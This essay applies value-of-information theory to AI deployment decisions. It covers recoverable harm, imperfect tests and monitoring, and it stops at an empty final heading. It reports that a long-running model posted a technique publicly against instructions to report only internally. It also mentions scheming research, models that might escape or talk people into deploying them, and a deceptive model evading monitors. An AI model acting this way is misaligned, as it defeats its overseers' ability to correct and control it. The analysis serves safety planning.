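# What alignment evidence is worth when it arrives after the decision to deploy

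## What is decided before the evidence comes in?

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, even when nobody is checking. A misaligned model pursues other goals, openly or covertly.

An alignment method is a procedure for producing an aligned model, usually a form of training. For example, deliberative alignment trains a model to reason through a written set of rules before it acts. OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research tested it against scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not set. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports a substantial drop in covert actions, but also warns that the field is unprepared for models that recognise when they are being tested and whose reasoning nobody can read.

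Developers need evidence to tell whether an alignment method has worked on a particular model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists the main kinds: fixed tests, monitoring during training, monitoring while the company's own staff use the model, simulated deployments, and audits in which testers try hard to provoke bad behaviour. These arrive at different times, so a company deciding whether to train, use or sell a new model has only some of them.

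### From training run to released weights

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, begins as a training run. The developer trains a neural network to predict huge quantities of text, then trains it further, largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards the better attempts. The decision at this stage is whether to make the model at all. Nearly everything is still reversible if the model stays under the company's control, since the company can stop the run, delete the weights (the numbers that hold what the model has learned) and lose only money and time. But *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), a post from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, notes that a model too risky to deploy might also be too dangerous to train, because it could escape or talk people into deploying it. The evidence at this stage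 is thin. It consists of the record of earlier models, experiments on small ones, tests of unfinished versions, and whatever monitoring of the run turns up.

Developers can also stop a training run partway, so continuing it is a separate decision. OpenAI paused some research runs in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites a security incident involving the company Hugging Face and early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which defines that level, required safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability and during development for a "Critical" one, regardless of release plans. A month after the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and proposed requiring structured safety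 documentation to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use the model before or without a public release. The company now decides how much of its code, computing power and research the model can access. It can withdraw that access in an afternoon, but the code the model has written and the experiments it has shaped are harder to undo. For similar reasons, *Beware delaying public deployment* places the real commitment at this stage. By then the finished model has gone through its tests and audits, and the first evidence from real work is starting to come in.

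Some developers then release the model to a few chosen partners, which exposes it to unfamiliar systems and to people with their own purposes. The developer can still cut off a partner's access but cannot undo what the partner has already done with the model.

Public release usually means that anyone can use the model through an app or a programming interface while the weights remain on the developer's machines. The developer can still restrict, retrain or withdraw the model, but it can't undo harm already done or take back outputs that rivals have collected to train their own models. Much of the law requiring evidence about models applies at this step. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, California's SB 53 requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish a report before they publicly deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The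 report must cover catastrophic risks, the evaluations and the role of outside evaluators. The EU AI Act requires evaluations and risk assessments for models above 10^25 operations as a condition of entering the European market. By the time of public release, a model may have been in use inside its company for months, as Claude Mythos was at Anthropic from February 2026.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy the model, alter it, and run it where the developer can't monitor it, and the developer can't recall it. Evidence keeps accumulating after release, probably faster than before, but the developer can no longer use it to correct the copies people already have.

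OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, matches precautions to stages, with sealed-off computing environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale after release. In real projects, stages overlap, and a public model may get new tools every few weeks. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) grants that advances and deployments may be spread out over time, with no single moment of launch. He models one launch anyway because the trade-offs are easier to see, and he expects them to carry over to the complicated case. That seems fair as long as each step is dated separately.

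### Why the most telling evidence comes late

Evidence from earlier models may not apply to a new one, most plainly because the new model can do things its predecessors could not. Testing a model too weak to deceive its testers does not show whether it would deceive them if it could. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that some problems will not appear at safe levels of capability, and that others may return after an early patch seemed to fix them. A model might not have a real chance to overpower its operators until the full danger is already present. He allowed that researchers could provoke such problems early, in the laboratory. For that to be enough, they would have to foresee all the relevant problems, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still work for the stronger system.

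Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, uses "dangerous inputs" for situations in which going rogue is a genuine option for the model and would succeed. Developers train and test on safe inputs, then need the good behaviour to carry over to dangerous ones. Good results on present models don't settle whether it will. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub, judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned but remained very worried about later ones.

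Real use is also longer and more varied than any test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on its own for very long stretches. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI had designed those tests for short jobs, and a model that keeps trying for hours has many more chances to do something unwanted than one that answers a question and stops. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict every behaviour, so testing has to be combined with monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back.

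Tests before deployment can also miss rare failures. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing something seriously wrong on each task, independently of the others. A test of 1,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of catching such a failure. For a 95% chance, the developer would need about 300,000 tasks, each as realistic as those in deployment. A public model that handles a million tasks a day would produce about ten failures on its first day, though they might go unnoticed.

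### Low stakes and high stakes

None of this would matter much if developers could always fix what they found. *Low stakes alignment* (2021), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, defines a situation as low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour counts, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Errors still happen in such a situation, but retraining changes the behaviour before anything irreversible happens.

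His formal version has three quantities. The model makes T decisions in a row. Let ρ (rho) be the most that any single decision can cost, compared with the best choice at that point and assuming aligned behaviour ever after. Let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before what happened can feed back into the model through training. *Low vs high stakes alignment*, a short restatement of the idea, puts the delay at one to three months or so. The goal is then a total shortfall, against a perfectly aligned model, that grows no faster than

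ρ × k × √T.

The square root is what makes this bearable. With a hundred times as many decisions, the permitted shortfall grows only tenfold, so the shortfall per decision drops to a tenth. The product ρk is roughly the damage a model can do before retraining catches up with it. If that is small next to everything at stake, the developer can afford to learn from mistakes. Otherwise the bound promises little in the short run. Because the shortfall grows more slowly than the number of decisions, Christiano notes, it does become small eventually, if the deployment lasts long enough relative to the stakes and to the time models need to learn. That is no help where one early error could end everything. (Mathematicians can prove a bound of this shape for well-behaved "convex" training problems. For neural networks Christiano offers reasons to expect something similar, and he says plainly that they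 fall short of a proof.)

ρ and k depend on how the developer uses the model, so the same weights can be low-stakes in one job and high-stakes in another. A model that drafts letters for a person to read has a small ρ. If the same model controls the systems that monitor and retrain it, a single error could remove the means of correcting all the later ones. Christiano's definition of a low-stakes world excludes this case by assuming that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from humans.

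Low-stakes settings can still cause harm. Christiano describes a world where every big change takes thousands of small steps and things still go badly, because people cannot understand the steps. Late evidence helps only if people can understand it.

The remaining settings are high-stakes ones, where a single error may be irreversible. Christiano called this half of the problem "handling catastrophes" and said he did not quite know how to formulate it. Much practical safety work amounts to keeping models out of these settings. Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* accepts that a developer may well build or even deploy a misaligned model, and it treats having tested safeguards to catch and fix the problem afterwards as a top priority.

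### The "first critical try"

The most extreme high-stakes case is an argument in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* that has divided the field for years. He wrote that humanity must get alignment right on the "first critical try" at a dangerous level of intelligence, because a misaligned system at that level would kill everyone and nobody could try again. Developers can learn plenty from weaker systems beforehand, but nobody could learn from that final failure.

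Carlsmith (2024) points out in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* that the phrase "first critical try", taken loosely, covers almost anything. Sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try because the bottle could hold deadly poison, but nobody worries because that is so unlikely. People also sometimes get hard things right the first time. The moon landing worked because engineers had learned enough in similar settings where less was at stake. The worry about AI therefore has to be more specific, namely that the safe settings may not resemble the dangerous one closely enough for people to learn what they need from them.

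Carlsmith then asked when such a moment would come, and tied it to a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to disempower all humans if it tried. A single AI agent might have that ability, and he thinks the world should work to make sure none ever does. A group of agents might have it if they could coordinate, which is harder to prevent once people rely on some AI systems to hold others in check. Or many agents might seek power separately and collectively disempower humans. Timing matters a great deal in that last case. If two agents break loose six months apart, people have time to deal with the first before the second, but they may not if the gap is only a few days.

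Carlsmith allows for several critical moments, each with a different trigger, and adds that nobody might know when one is under way. Getting through one doesn't rule out another, since somebody may build a stronger system next. Others object to the word "first" because, they argue, developers will have aligned many general systems before any could overpower humanity, and will learn something from each attempt that applies to the next.

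Yudkowsky replied in May 2026 with *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). He argued that many small recoverable errors do not make the whole undertaking recoverable, just as surviving many lost skirmishes does not mean a country could recover from losing the war. His best example is the Viking 1 lander on Mars. Its engineers had built it to accept software updates from Earth, but in November 1982 an update meant to maintain the battery overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, and the lander could receive no further updates. Christiano's low-stakes condition excludes mistakes like this one, which destroy the means of correcting them.

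The comments under the post identify the disagreement more clearly than the post does. One commenter collected earlier replies, among them Christiano's complaint that Yudkowsky often treats "you must get the critical try right" as if it meant "you can learn nothing before it". Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, had suggested that models may try to deceive before they are any good at it, which would give developers some chances to practise. Defenders answered that Yudkowsky's claim had always been about learning *enough*. Another reader concluded that the dispute is about how much of what researchers learn from weaker systems transfers to the dangerous one, and that the post gives no way to estimate this. That seems right. Space probes and fortifications show that too little can transfer, but we can't use them to estimate how much will transfer for AI.

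The argument also doesn't obviously depend on a sudden leap in ability. The writer Clara Collier criticised Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for relying on an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, without explaining why to expect one. *Contra Collier on IABIED* argues that the core case doesn't need one. Slower progress would give developers more systems to learn from, but there would still be a first system they could not stop.

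Having many critical tries is not reassuring if failure at any of them is irreversible. If each try carries an independent 1% chance of disaster, the chance of getting through a hundred without one is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the tries never end, disaster is certain in the long run unless the individual risks shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. So the number of tries matters less than what developers learn from each one about the next.

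### The decision and the evidence

Each of these cases has two key dates. On one, the developer commits to a step it cannot fully undo, such as training, internal deployment or release. On the other, the telling evidence about the model's alignment arrives. Early evidence is what the developer has before it commits, and it is usually weaker than late evidence, which arrives only afterward.

Whether evidence is early or late depends on the decision it is meant to inform. What OpenAI learned from its long-running model came after the decision to let staff use it, but before the decision to let them use it again. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, relies on such later use, since its risk assessments draw on other deployed models, monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents. When the stakes are low, the harm from waiting for evidence is limited to whatever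 goes wrong in the meantime, but when they are high, the evidence may arrive when nobody is in a position to act on it.

A developer can try to get the evidence sooner with better tests, or delay the decision. Both have drawbacks, so the developer has to decide how much effort and delay to accept to have the evidence before the decision, and what to do if it still hasn't arrived when the decision is due.

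## What is evidence worth before a decision, and what is left of its worth afterwards?

A developer needs a measure of what a piece of evidence is worth to judge how much effort or delay it deserves. Decision theorists use the *value of information*, which is how much better the decision-maker expects a decision to turn out if they see the evidence first. In money, it is the most they should pay to see the evidence before deciding. The idea took its working form in the 1960s. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reissued 2000), Raiffa and Schlaifer set out to make the theory of utility and subjective probability (a person's degree of belief) usable on ordinary sampling problems. Ronald Howard's paper *Information Value Theory* followed in 1966.

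On this definition, evidence has value only relative to a decision. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson wrote in 1931 about a photographer who must decide whether to travel to a country town on Sunday to take pictures that need fine weather. A reliable forecast on Saturday night is worth something if he would stay at home after a bad one. If he will go regardless, because he has promised to visit his sister there, the forecast is worth nothing for that decision, though it may still help him with another, such as which coat to wear.

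### Why free evidence never hurts beforehand

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence, seen before a choice, never lowers the expected value of choosing. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) retraces the argument and the puzzle behind it. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had posed the puzzle in 1957 by imagining a bet on a horse named Eclipse, made knowing only that the champion jockey will ride, or knowing that and a great deal more. On one view of probability then current, each of the two resulting probabilities is correct relative to its own evidence, which doesn't explain why anyone should prefer the one based on more evidence. Good's answer was that the better-informed bettor can expect to do at least as well.

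The proof takes a few lines. Let a be any act open to the decision-maker and e any result the evidence could show. P(e) is the probability of that result, V(a, e) is the expected value of act a for someone who has seen it, and Σ means adding up over all possible results. Someone who decides without looking must pick one act to cover every result, and can expect at best

max over a of [ Σ P(e) × V(a, e) ].

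Someone who looks first can pick a fresh act for each result, and can expect

Σ P(e) × [ max over a of V(a, e) ].

Let a\* be the best act for someone who decides without seeing the evidence. Someone who sees the result e first can still choose a\*, so their best act given e is at least as good as a\*. This is true for every e, so it is also true on average, weighting each result by its probability. The expected utility of deciding after seeing the evidence is therefore at least as high as that of deciding without it, and it is higher if some result with a positive probability would make another act better than a\*.

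Before Good, Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem in the 1920s but never published it, Hosiasson made a closely related argument in her 1931 paper, and Leonard Savage proved the result in 1954. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* collects exceptions, such as a plot summary that ruins a crime novel. The theorem also fails under some rival rules for making decisions.

For a developer, the conditions behind the proof matter more than the exceptions. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* states them. Gathering the evidence must not change the facts that matter, and the acts available afterwards must be as good as the ones available before. Skyrms illustrates a breach with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, and is sure it is dry because he has already lit it. A developer that releases a model worldwide to find out whether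 it was safe to release makes the same mistake.

The decision-maker must also be certain to react sensibly to the evidence. Skyrms gives the example of a "compulsive loser", who reads the evidence correctly and then picks the worst act available. Companies can also fail this condition in more ordinary ways.

### Two states and a threshold

To apply this to AI, suppose that an alignment method either works on a new model or doesn't. The developer gives "it works" a probability p, its prior. If the method works, deploying brings a gain B. If it doesn't, deploying brings a loss L. Holding back brings 0, which is just the point from which B and L count. Deploying is then worth

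pB − (1 − p)L,

and this is positive when p is greater than L/(B + L), the *deployment threshold*. Below the threshold the developer does better to hold back.

Suppose B = 1 and L = 20, so that the loss from deploying a misaligned model is twenty times the gain from deploying an aligned one. The threshold is then 20/21, or about 0.952. A developer with a prior of 0.97 is above it, and the expected value of deploying is 0.97 − 0.60 = 0.37. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for a real model. The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to B. If the loss is 100 times the gain, the threshold is 0.990, and at 1,000 times it is 0.999. A developer who thinks the loss would be that large needs more confidence than most people claim for any alignment method.

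Now suppose perfect evidence arrives the day before the decision. With probability 0.97 it shows the method worked, and the developer deploys and gains 1. With probability 0.03 it shows the method did not work, and the developer does not deploy and gets 0. The expected value rises from 0.37 to 0.97, so the evidence is worth 0.60.

There is a quicker way to get that figure. The lecture notes *The value of information* show that perfect evidence is worth exactly the expected opportunity loss of the best act without it. Here the best act is to deploy, which carries a 3% chance of an opportunity loss of 20. All the worth of the evidence therefore comes from the 3% of cases where it would stop the release. In the other 97%, the developer pays for the evidence, waits for it, and then deploys anyway, so good evidence will usually look like a waste of money in hindsight.

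The same rule works below the threshold. At p = 0.93 the best act is to hold back, which passes up a gain of 1 with probability 0.93, so perfect evidence is worth 0.93. Its worth is highest at the threshold, where the developer is indifferent between deploying and holding back, and falls on both sides. At p = 0.99 it is only 0.20. Real tests are worth less than these figures because they miss some misaligned models and flag some aligned ones. At p = 0.97, therefore, no test justifies a delay that loses more than 0.60.

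### After an irrevocable choice

If the same perfect evidence arrives the day after release, and nothing about the release can be undone, the maximum in each of Good's two formulas covers only one act, "deployed". Both formulas therefore give 0.37. The theorem still holds, but the evidence adds no value, however strong it is, because there is no other act left to choose.

Late evidence does keep some worth through choices that are still open. The developer may be able to withdraw the model or repair it. Call the part of the loss that it can still avert, once late evidence reveals a misaligned model, the *recoverable share*, r. Misalignment then costs (1 − r)L, and deploying is worth

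pB − (1 − p)(1 − r)L.

With r at one half and the prior at 0.97, that is 0.97 − 0.30 = 0.67. Late evidence has added 0.30, half of what the same evidence would have been worth in time. This is a general rule for a developer that would have deployed in any case: late evidence keeps a fraction r of its value. (The formula assumes that the late evidence is perfect, so that nobody withdraws an aligned model by mistake.)

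The other decision still open concerns the next model. Suppose that the developer plans to use the same method on it, with the same gains and losses, and that the method works on both models or on neither. The outcome for the first model then shows whether the method will work on the second before the developer has to decide. That evidence is worth 0.60 to the second decision, even if the first model could not be recalled. In practice it is worth less, because results carry over only partly from one model to the next.

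Evidence that arrives after the decision can also be worth nothing. If the first model's failure is bad enough that nobody gets to make a second decision, people can only ever receive good news, and the developer would have deployed on good news anyway. The 0.60 came entirely from being able to act on bad news. This is the arithmetic behind Yudkowsky's point that nobody learns from the final failure.

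### How the prospect of late evidence changes the earlier choice

So far we have assumed that the developer would deploy anyway. But expecting to be able to react to later evidence gives a developer another reason to deploy, which can change its decision before any of that evidence arrives.

At a prior of 0.93, a release that nobody can undo is worth 0.93 − 1.40 = −0.47, so the developer should hold back. If the developer can avert half the loss, the same release is worth 0.93 − 0.70 = +0.23, so it should deploy. The threshold for deploying has dropped from 0.952 to 10/11, or about 0.909, even though nobody has learned anything more about the model's alignment. The table gives the figures for three priors.

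| Probability that the method works | Deploying, nothing recoverable | Deploying, half the loss recoverable | Worth of perfect evidence in time, if nothing is recoverable | Worth of late evidence, if half is recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | +0.37 | +0.67 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.93 | −0.47 | +0.23 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| 0.90 | −1.10 | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |

At 0.93, late evidence improves the outcome of deploying by 0.70, from −0.47 to 0.23. It is worth only 0.23, because without it the developer could hold back and get 0. At 0.90, it is worth nothing, because the developer should hold back with or without it.

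The less sure the developer is of its method, the more of the loss it must be able to recover for deployment to make sense. The break-even share is about 34% at a prior of 0.93, 55% at 0.90 and 80% at 0.80. At even odds it is 95%, which only a very low-stakes deployment could meet. Christiano's low-stakes settings are roughly those where nearly all of the loss is recoverable.

Early evidence is worth less to a developer that can effectively reverse a deployment. At 0.97, with half the loss recoverable, perfect evidence before release is worth 0.30 more than deploying at once, down from 0.60. Such a developer can reasonably accept less delay for testing.

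Second, a mistake about the recoverable share is as dangerous as a mistake about alignment. A developer that puts the probability of alignment at 0.93 and believes it can avert half the loss will deploy. If it can avert only a fifth, the release is worth −0.19, and it should have held back. Even if the estimate is right, the developer has accepted an expected loss of 0.70 for an expected gain of 0.93. That is a good trade for someone who bears both, but it leaves people who bear only the loss worse off in expectation.

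### What sets the recoverable share

Multiplying three numbers gives a rough estimate of the recoverable share: the fraction of the harm still to come when the developer reacts, the fraction of that harm it can stop or repair, and the probability that it reacts at all. Suppose a misaligned model would do its harm evenly over 100 days. Monitoring takes 20 days to reveal the problem and withdrawal takes another 5, so three-quarters of the harm is still to come. A fifth of that would come from copies and outputs beyond the developer's reach, which leaves 60% of the total. If the developer has a five-in-six chance of acting on the evidence, the recoverable share is one half.

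Because the share is the product of these numbers, one low number keeps it low even when the others are high. Instant detection would raise the share in this example only from 50% to 63%. If nine-tenths of the remaining harm came through copies, the share would drop to about 6%, and the deployment threshold would be almost the same as if nothing were recoverable.

How much speed of detection matters depends on how the harm builds up. If it doubles every ten days for 100 days, only about 3% of it has happened by day 50, and a developer that finds the problem then can still prevent nearly all of it. If all the harm comes in the first hour, finding the problem on the second day prevents none of it. OpenAI has built its internal monitoring for the fast cases. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes successive layers of monitoring: probes that read the model's internal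 activity, then AI reviewers and investigators, then people, so that somebody can step in before an incident escalates. According to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*, the company aims for an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power that runs the monitored models. By the base numbers, raising the recoverable share from zero to one half is worth 30% of everything an aligned model would bring, so the monitoring may well be worth the computing power it uses.

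Thirty minutes does not help with harm that takes months to appear. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, a plan for responding to incidents with deployed models, point out that some bad outcomes take time to develop, and that users keep finding ways to make a released model more capable, for instance by giving it new tools. A model that was safe in its first month may therefore be unsafe by its sixth. They also warn that a deceptive model might recognise monitoring and cooperate until it can evade it.

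That last warning affects how the developer should estimate the recoverable share. The share matters only if the model is misaligned, so the developer has to estimate how quickly it would catch a misaligned model, which may be trying to avoid detection. A developer that relies on a good record of catching clumsy misbehaviour in mostly well-behaved models will tend to estimate too high a share.

Once the developer knows, it needs some way to intervene. OpenAI has built a central switch for its research systems, and OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the model's output halts within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. The switch also stops output if Control Room itself breaks down, which solves the problem of the Viking lander for one kind of failure.

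Public products are harder to stop because people depend on them. O'Brien and colleagues therefore list milder steps than a shutdown: blocking particular users, limiting how much each user can use the model, removing features, and banning certain uses. In one of their hypothetical cases, a company raises the hourly limit on prompts, and users respond by building autonomous agents, some of which become part of a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers, such as emergency services and energy firms, for whom a sudden cut would itself be dangerous. As more customers come to rely on a model, withdrawing it does more damage, and the recoverable share shrinks unless those customers have an alternative.

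None of this works on published weights, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases of 2025. OpenAI could restore an earlier version of GPT-4o when an update turned out badly. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b because it had published the weights, and people were still downloading the model more than 3 million times a month. A developer can publish a corrected version, but the fix only works where downstream developers choose to adopt it (*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). People can also retrain their copies in ways that undo the original alignment, so even a correct prior for the released model may not describe what is in use a year later.

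Two thresholds can therefore apply to the same model. With the base numbers and a prior of 0.93, a developer could be right both to offer a model through its own servers, where half the loss is recoverable, and to refuse to publish the weights. Publishing the weights does let outside researchers study the model closely. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier. Such late evidence is mostly useful for decisions about later models. Theft has the same effect on the recoverable share as publication, without the research benefit, so a developer that relies on being able to withdraw a model is also relying on its security to prevent theft.

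Copies of a model's *output* are easier to overlook. The long-running model that OpenAI paused in 2026 had posted a new training technique to a public contest on the code-sharing site GitHub, although it had been told to report only inside the company. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record entries cite it, including one from Anthropic's model Opus 4.7, which had picked up the technique during testing by an outside company. The technique was harmless and apparently rather good, but an idea from a model that OpenAI was about to pause had reached a rival model's work before anyone could withdraw it.

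Models can influence their successors much more inside a company, where they now write code, produce training data and help to test new models. If a misaligned model has shaped the next one, withdrawing it removes only part of the problem. The developer would also have to find everything the model contributed to and decide what to redo, and late evidence about the first model would raise doubts about the second. There is little direct evidence yet on how much misalignment would pass down this way. A developer that can't trace a model's contributions should probably assume a lower recoverable share than its withdrawal system alone would suggest.

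The last of the three numbers is the chance that anybody acts on the evidence. O'Brien and colleagues list the reasons a company might not: damage to its reputation, lost revenue, legal exposure, and the fear that competitors will pull ahead while its model is off the market. A company that would carry on whatever its monitors found is like Skyrms's compulsive loser, and its late evidence is worth nothing, however good the monitors are.

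In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of its AI development for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had done so over safety concerns, and notes that its written policy had committed it to pausing. That is some evidence that a rule written in advance can hold when it becomes inconvenient, though a two-week pause was not a very demanding test. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) adds that OpenAI was rewriting the policy document, and that Anthropic considered such a pause unnecessary because its guardrails already prevented the behaviours that might require one. Anthropic may have been right, but outsiders can't easily tell a company whose safeguards make a pause unnecessary from one that would rather not pause.

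It is harder for a company to do nothing about a worrying finding once it has published it, because outsiders can at least ask what it did in response. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months.

### Why the means of reversal have to come first

The calculation should include only the share that the developer could actually recover on the day it deploys. Several things that recovery depends on, including control of the weights, are very hard to add later. Customers who have built a service around a model will resist a cut-off that their contract never mentioned, so O'Brien and colleagues want developers to agree on such restrictions with customers beforehand. They also want developers to settle in advance which findings trigger a response, who has the authority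 to order it, and what customers can switch to. In the example of harm spread evenly over 100 days, a company that starts on these questions only after the alarm is raised lets another tenth of the harm happen for every ten days it takes to answer them.

Gradual release helps for the same reason. Casper and colleagues recommend that developers of open-weight models first offer partial access, so they can watch for unexpected uses and change their plans while they still can. OpenAI could pause, repair and restore its long-running model because it had limited and monitored the model's use from the start.

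The formula also shows how much preparation is worthwhile. At a prior of 0.97, each ten percentage points of recoverable share add 0.06 to the value of deploying, starting with the first ten. At 0.93, the first third adds nothing, because the developer should still hold back. Beyond that break-even point, each ten points add 0.14. At this lower prior, releasing the model with a half-finished withdrawal system that could avert 30% of the loss is worth −0.05. The developer does better to finish the system and hold the model back until it works, even if it expects to finish by next quarter.

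## How much is earlier but weaker evidence worth?

A developer never has perfect evidence before release, but it can have a test, which may miss a misaligned model or flag an aligned one. The test's *catch rate* is the probability that it flags a misaligned model, and its *false-alarm rate* is the probability that it flags an aligned one. A perfect test would have a catch rate of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0.

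### What an imperfect test is worth

Take the developer with a prior of 0.97, who would deploy if there were no test, and suppose it now holds the model back whenever the test raises a flag. The test helps if the model is misaligned and the test catches it, which saves L. It hurts if the test flags an aligned model, which gives up B. On balance it is worth

(1 − p) × catch rate × L − p × false-alarm rate × B,

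or zero if that is negative, because the developer can always ignore the test.

With the base numbers (B = 1 and L = 20), a test with a catch rate of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 is worth 0.300 − 0.097 = 0.203, about a third of the 0.60 that perfect evidence would be worth. In 1,000 cases like this one, the test would raise 112 flags, and 97 of them would be false. The developer should still hold back every flagged model, because the loss from releasing a misaligned model is twenty times the loss from holding back an aligned one.

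If the catch rate is only 0.15, the sum is 0.090 − 0.097, which is negative, so the test is worth zero. A flag would lower the probability of alignment from 0.97 to about 0.956, still above the deployment threshold of 0.952, so the developer would deploy whatever the result. The catch rate has to exceed about 0.162 for the test to be worth anything.

A high catch rate isn't enough either, because a test's value depends on the gap between how often it flags misaligned models and how often it flags aligned ones. A test that flags 90% of misaligned models and 85% of aligned ones is worth nothing here. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this point about red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to provoke harmful behaviour. Developers usually report how often the attacks succeed, but an attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models gives no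 evidence about which kind the developer has. In one of Kaur's examples, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, that is as reassuring as a clean run on about 4,400 fixed prompts, where an unsafe model would do harm on one prompt in 1,000 and a safe one on one in 2,000.

The threshold for a flag should also depend on how often safe and unsafe models give harmful answers. Suppose an unsafe model would give a harmful answer to 1% of prompts and a safe one to 0.5%. Over 520 prompts, the unsafe model would give about five harmful answers on average. By Kaur's figures, a model that gives just one is then more likely to be safe than it seemed before the test.

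The formula assumes that a flagged model is not deployed, but in practice a flag usually starts an investigation. Suppose the investigation always finds the truth, and delays an aligned model long enough to lose a tenth of its gain. The 0.5/0.1 test is then worth 0.290, and the test with a catch rate of 0.15, which was worthless without the investigation, is worth 0.080. To gain as much by improving the first test instead, the developer would have to raise its catch rate to about 0.65, which may well cost more than a good way of checking flags.

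### Why people disagree about which tests to run

The same test can be worth a lot to one person and nothing to another, even if they agree about its error rates. This is easiest to see in odds. If the prior probability that the model is aligned is 0.97, the odds that it is misaligned are 3 to 97, or about 0.031. A flag multiplies these odds by the catch rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 5 for the 0.5/0.1 test. A clean result multiplies them by (1 − catch rate)/(1 − false-alarm rate), which is about 0.56. The developer should deploy if the odds are below B/L, or 0.05.

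The test can therefore change the decision only if a flag would raise the odds above 0.05 and a clean result would leave them below it. That requires prior odds between 0.01 and 0.09, which corresponds to a prior between about 0.917 and 0.990. Someone with a prior above that range would deploy even after a flag, and someone with a prior below it would hold back even after a clean result.

People outside this range need different tests. Someone below the deployment threshold would hold back anyway, so for them the worth of a test comes from its clean results:

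p × (1 − false-alarm rate) × B − (1 − p) × (1 − catch rate) × L,

or again zero if that is negative. They need a test that misses very little, even if it raises many false alarms. A very confident person needs a test whose flags are hard to dismiss, even if it raises few of them. The table compares three tests at three priors.

| Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Worth at a prior of 0.90 | Worth at 0.97 | Worth at 0.99 |
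|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.203 | 0.001 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.440 | 0.182 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.170 | 0.050 |
| 1 (perfect) | 0 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.200 |

So when a worried outsider demands a test that the company considers a waste of time, both can be reasoning correctly from their own priors. For the same reason, a company that chooses its tests by its own prior will tend to skip the ones that would reassure its critics.

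Reassuring a sceptic can take a great deal of evidence. Kaur imagines a regulator who starts at even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. To justify release, a clean result would have to shift the odds by a factor of 100. If an unsafe model does harm on one prompt in 100, and a safe one half as often, this takes 915 independent prompts. The number rises to 92,097 if the unsafe model does harm on only one prompt in 10,000 and the safe one still half as often.

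In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved that one test is at least as valuable as another to every decision-maker, in every decision, exactly when the second can be produced by adding noise to the first. For example, randomly discarding half the flags from the 0.5/0.1 test produces a test with rates of 0.25 and 0.05. At a prior of 0.97, the noisier test is worth half as much, and no one could prefer it to the original, whatever their prior or stakes.

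For tests with two results and two possible states, Blackwell's condition ranks one test above another if its flag raises the odds of misalignment at least as much and its clean result lowers them at least as much. Flags from the three imperfect tests in the table multiply the odds by 5, 2.4 and 30, and clean results multiply them by 0.56, 0.08 and 0.71. None of these tests beats another on both counts, so Blackwell's ordering doesn't rank them. Most pairs of experiments can't be ranked this way either, and which one is better depends on who has to decide.

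### Evidence carried over from an older model

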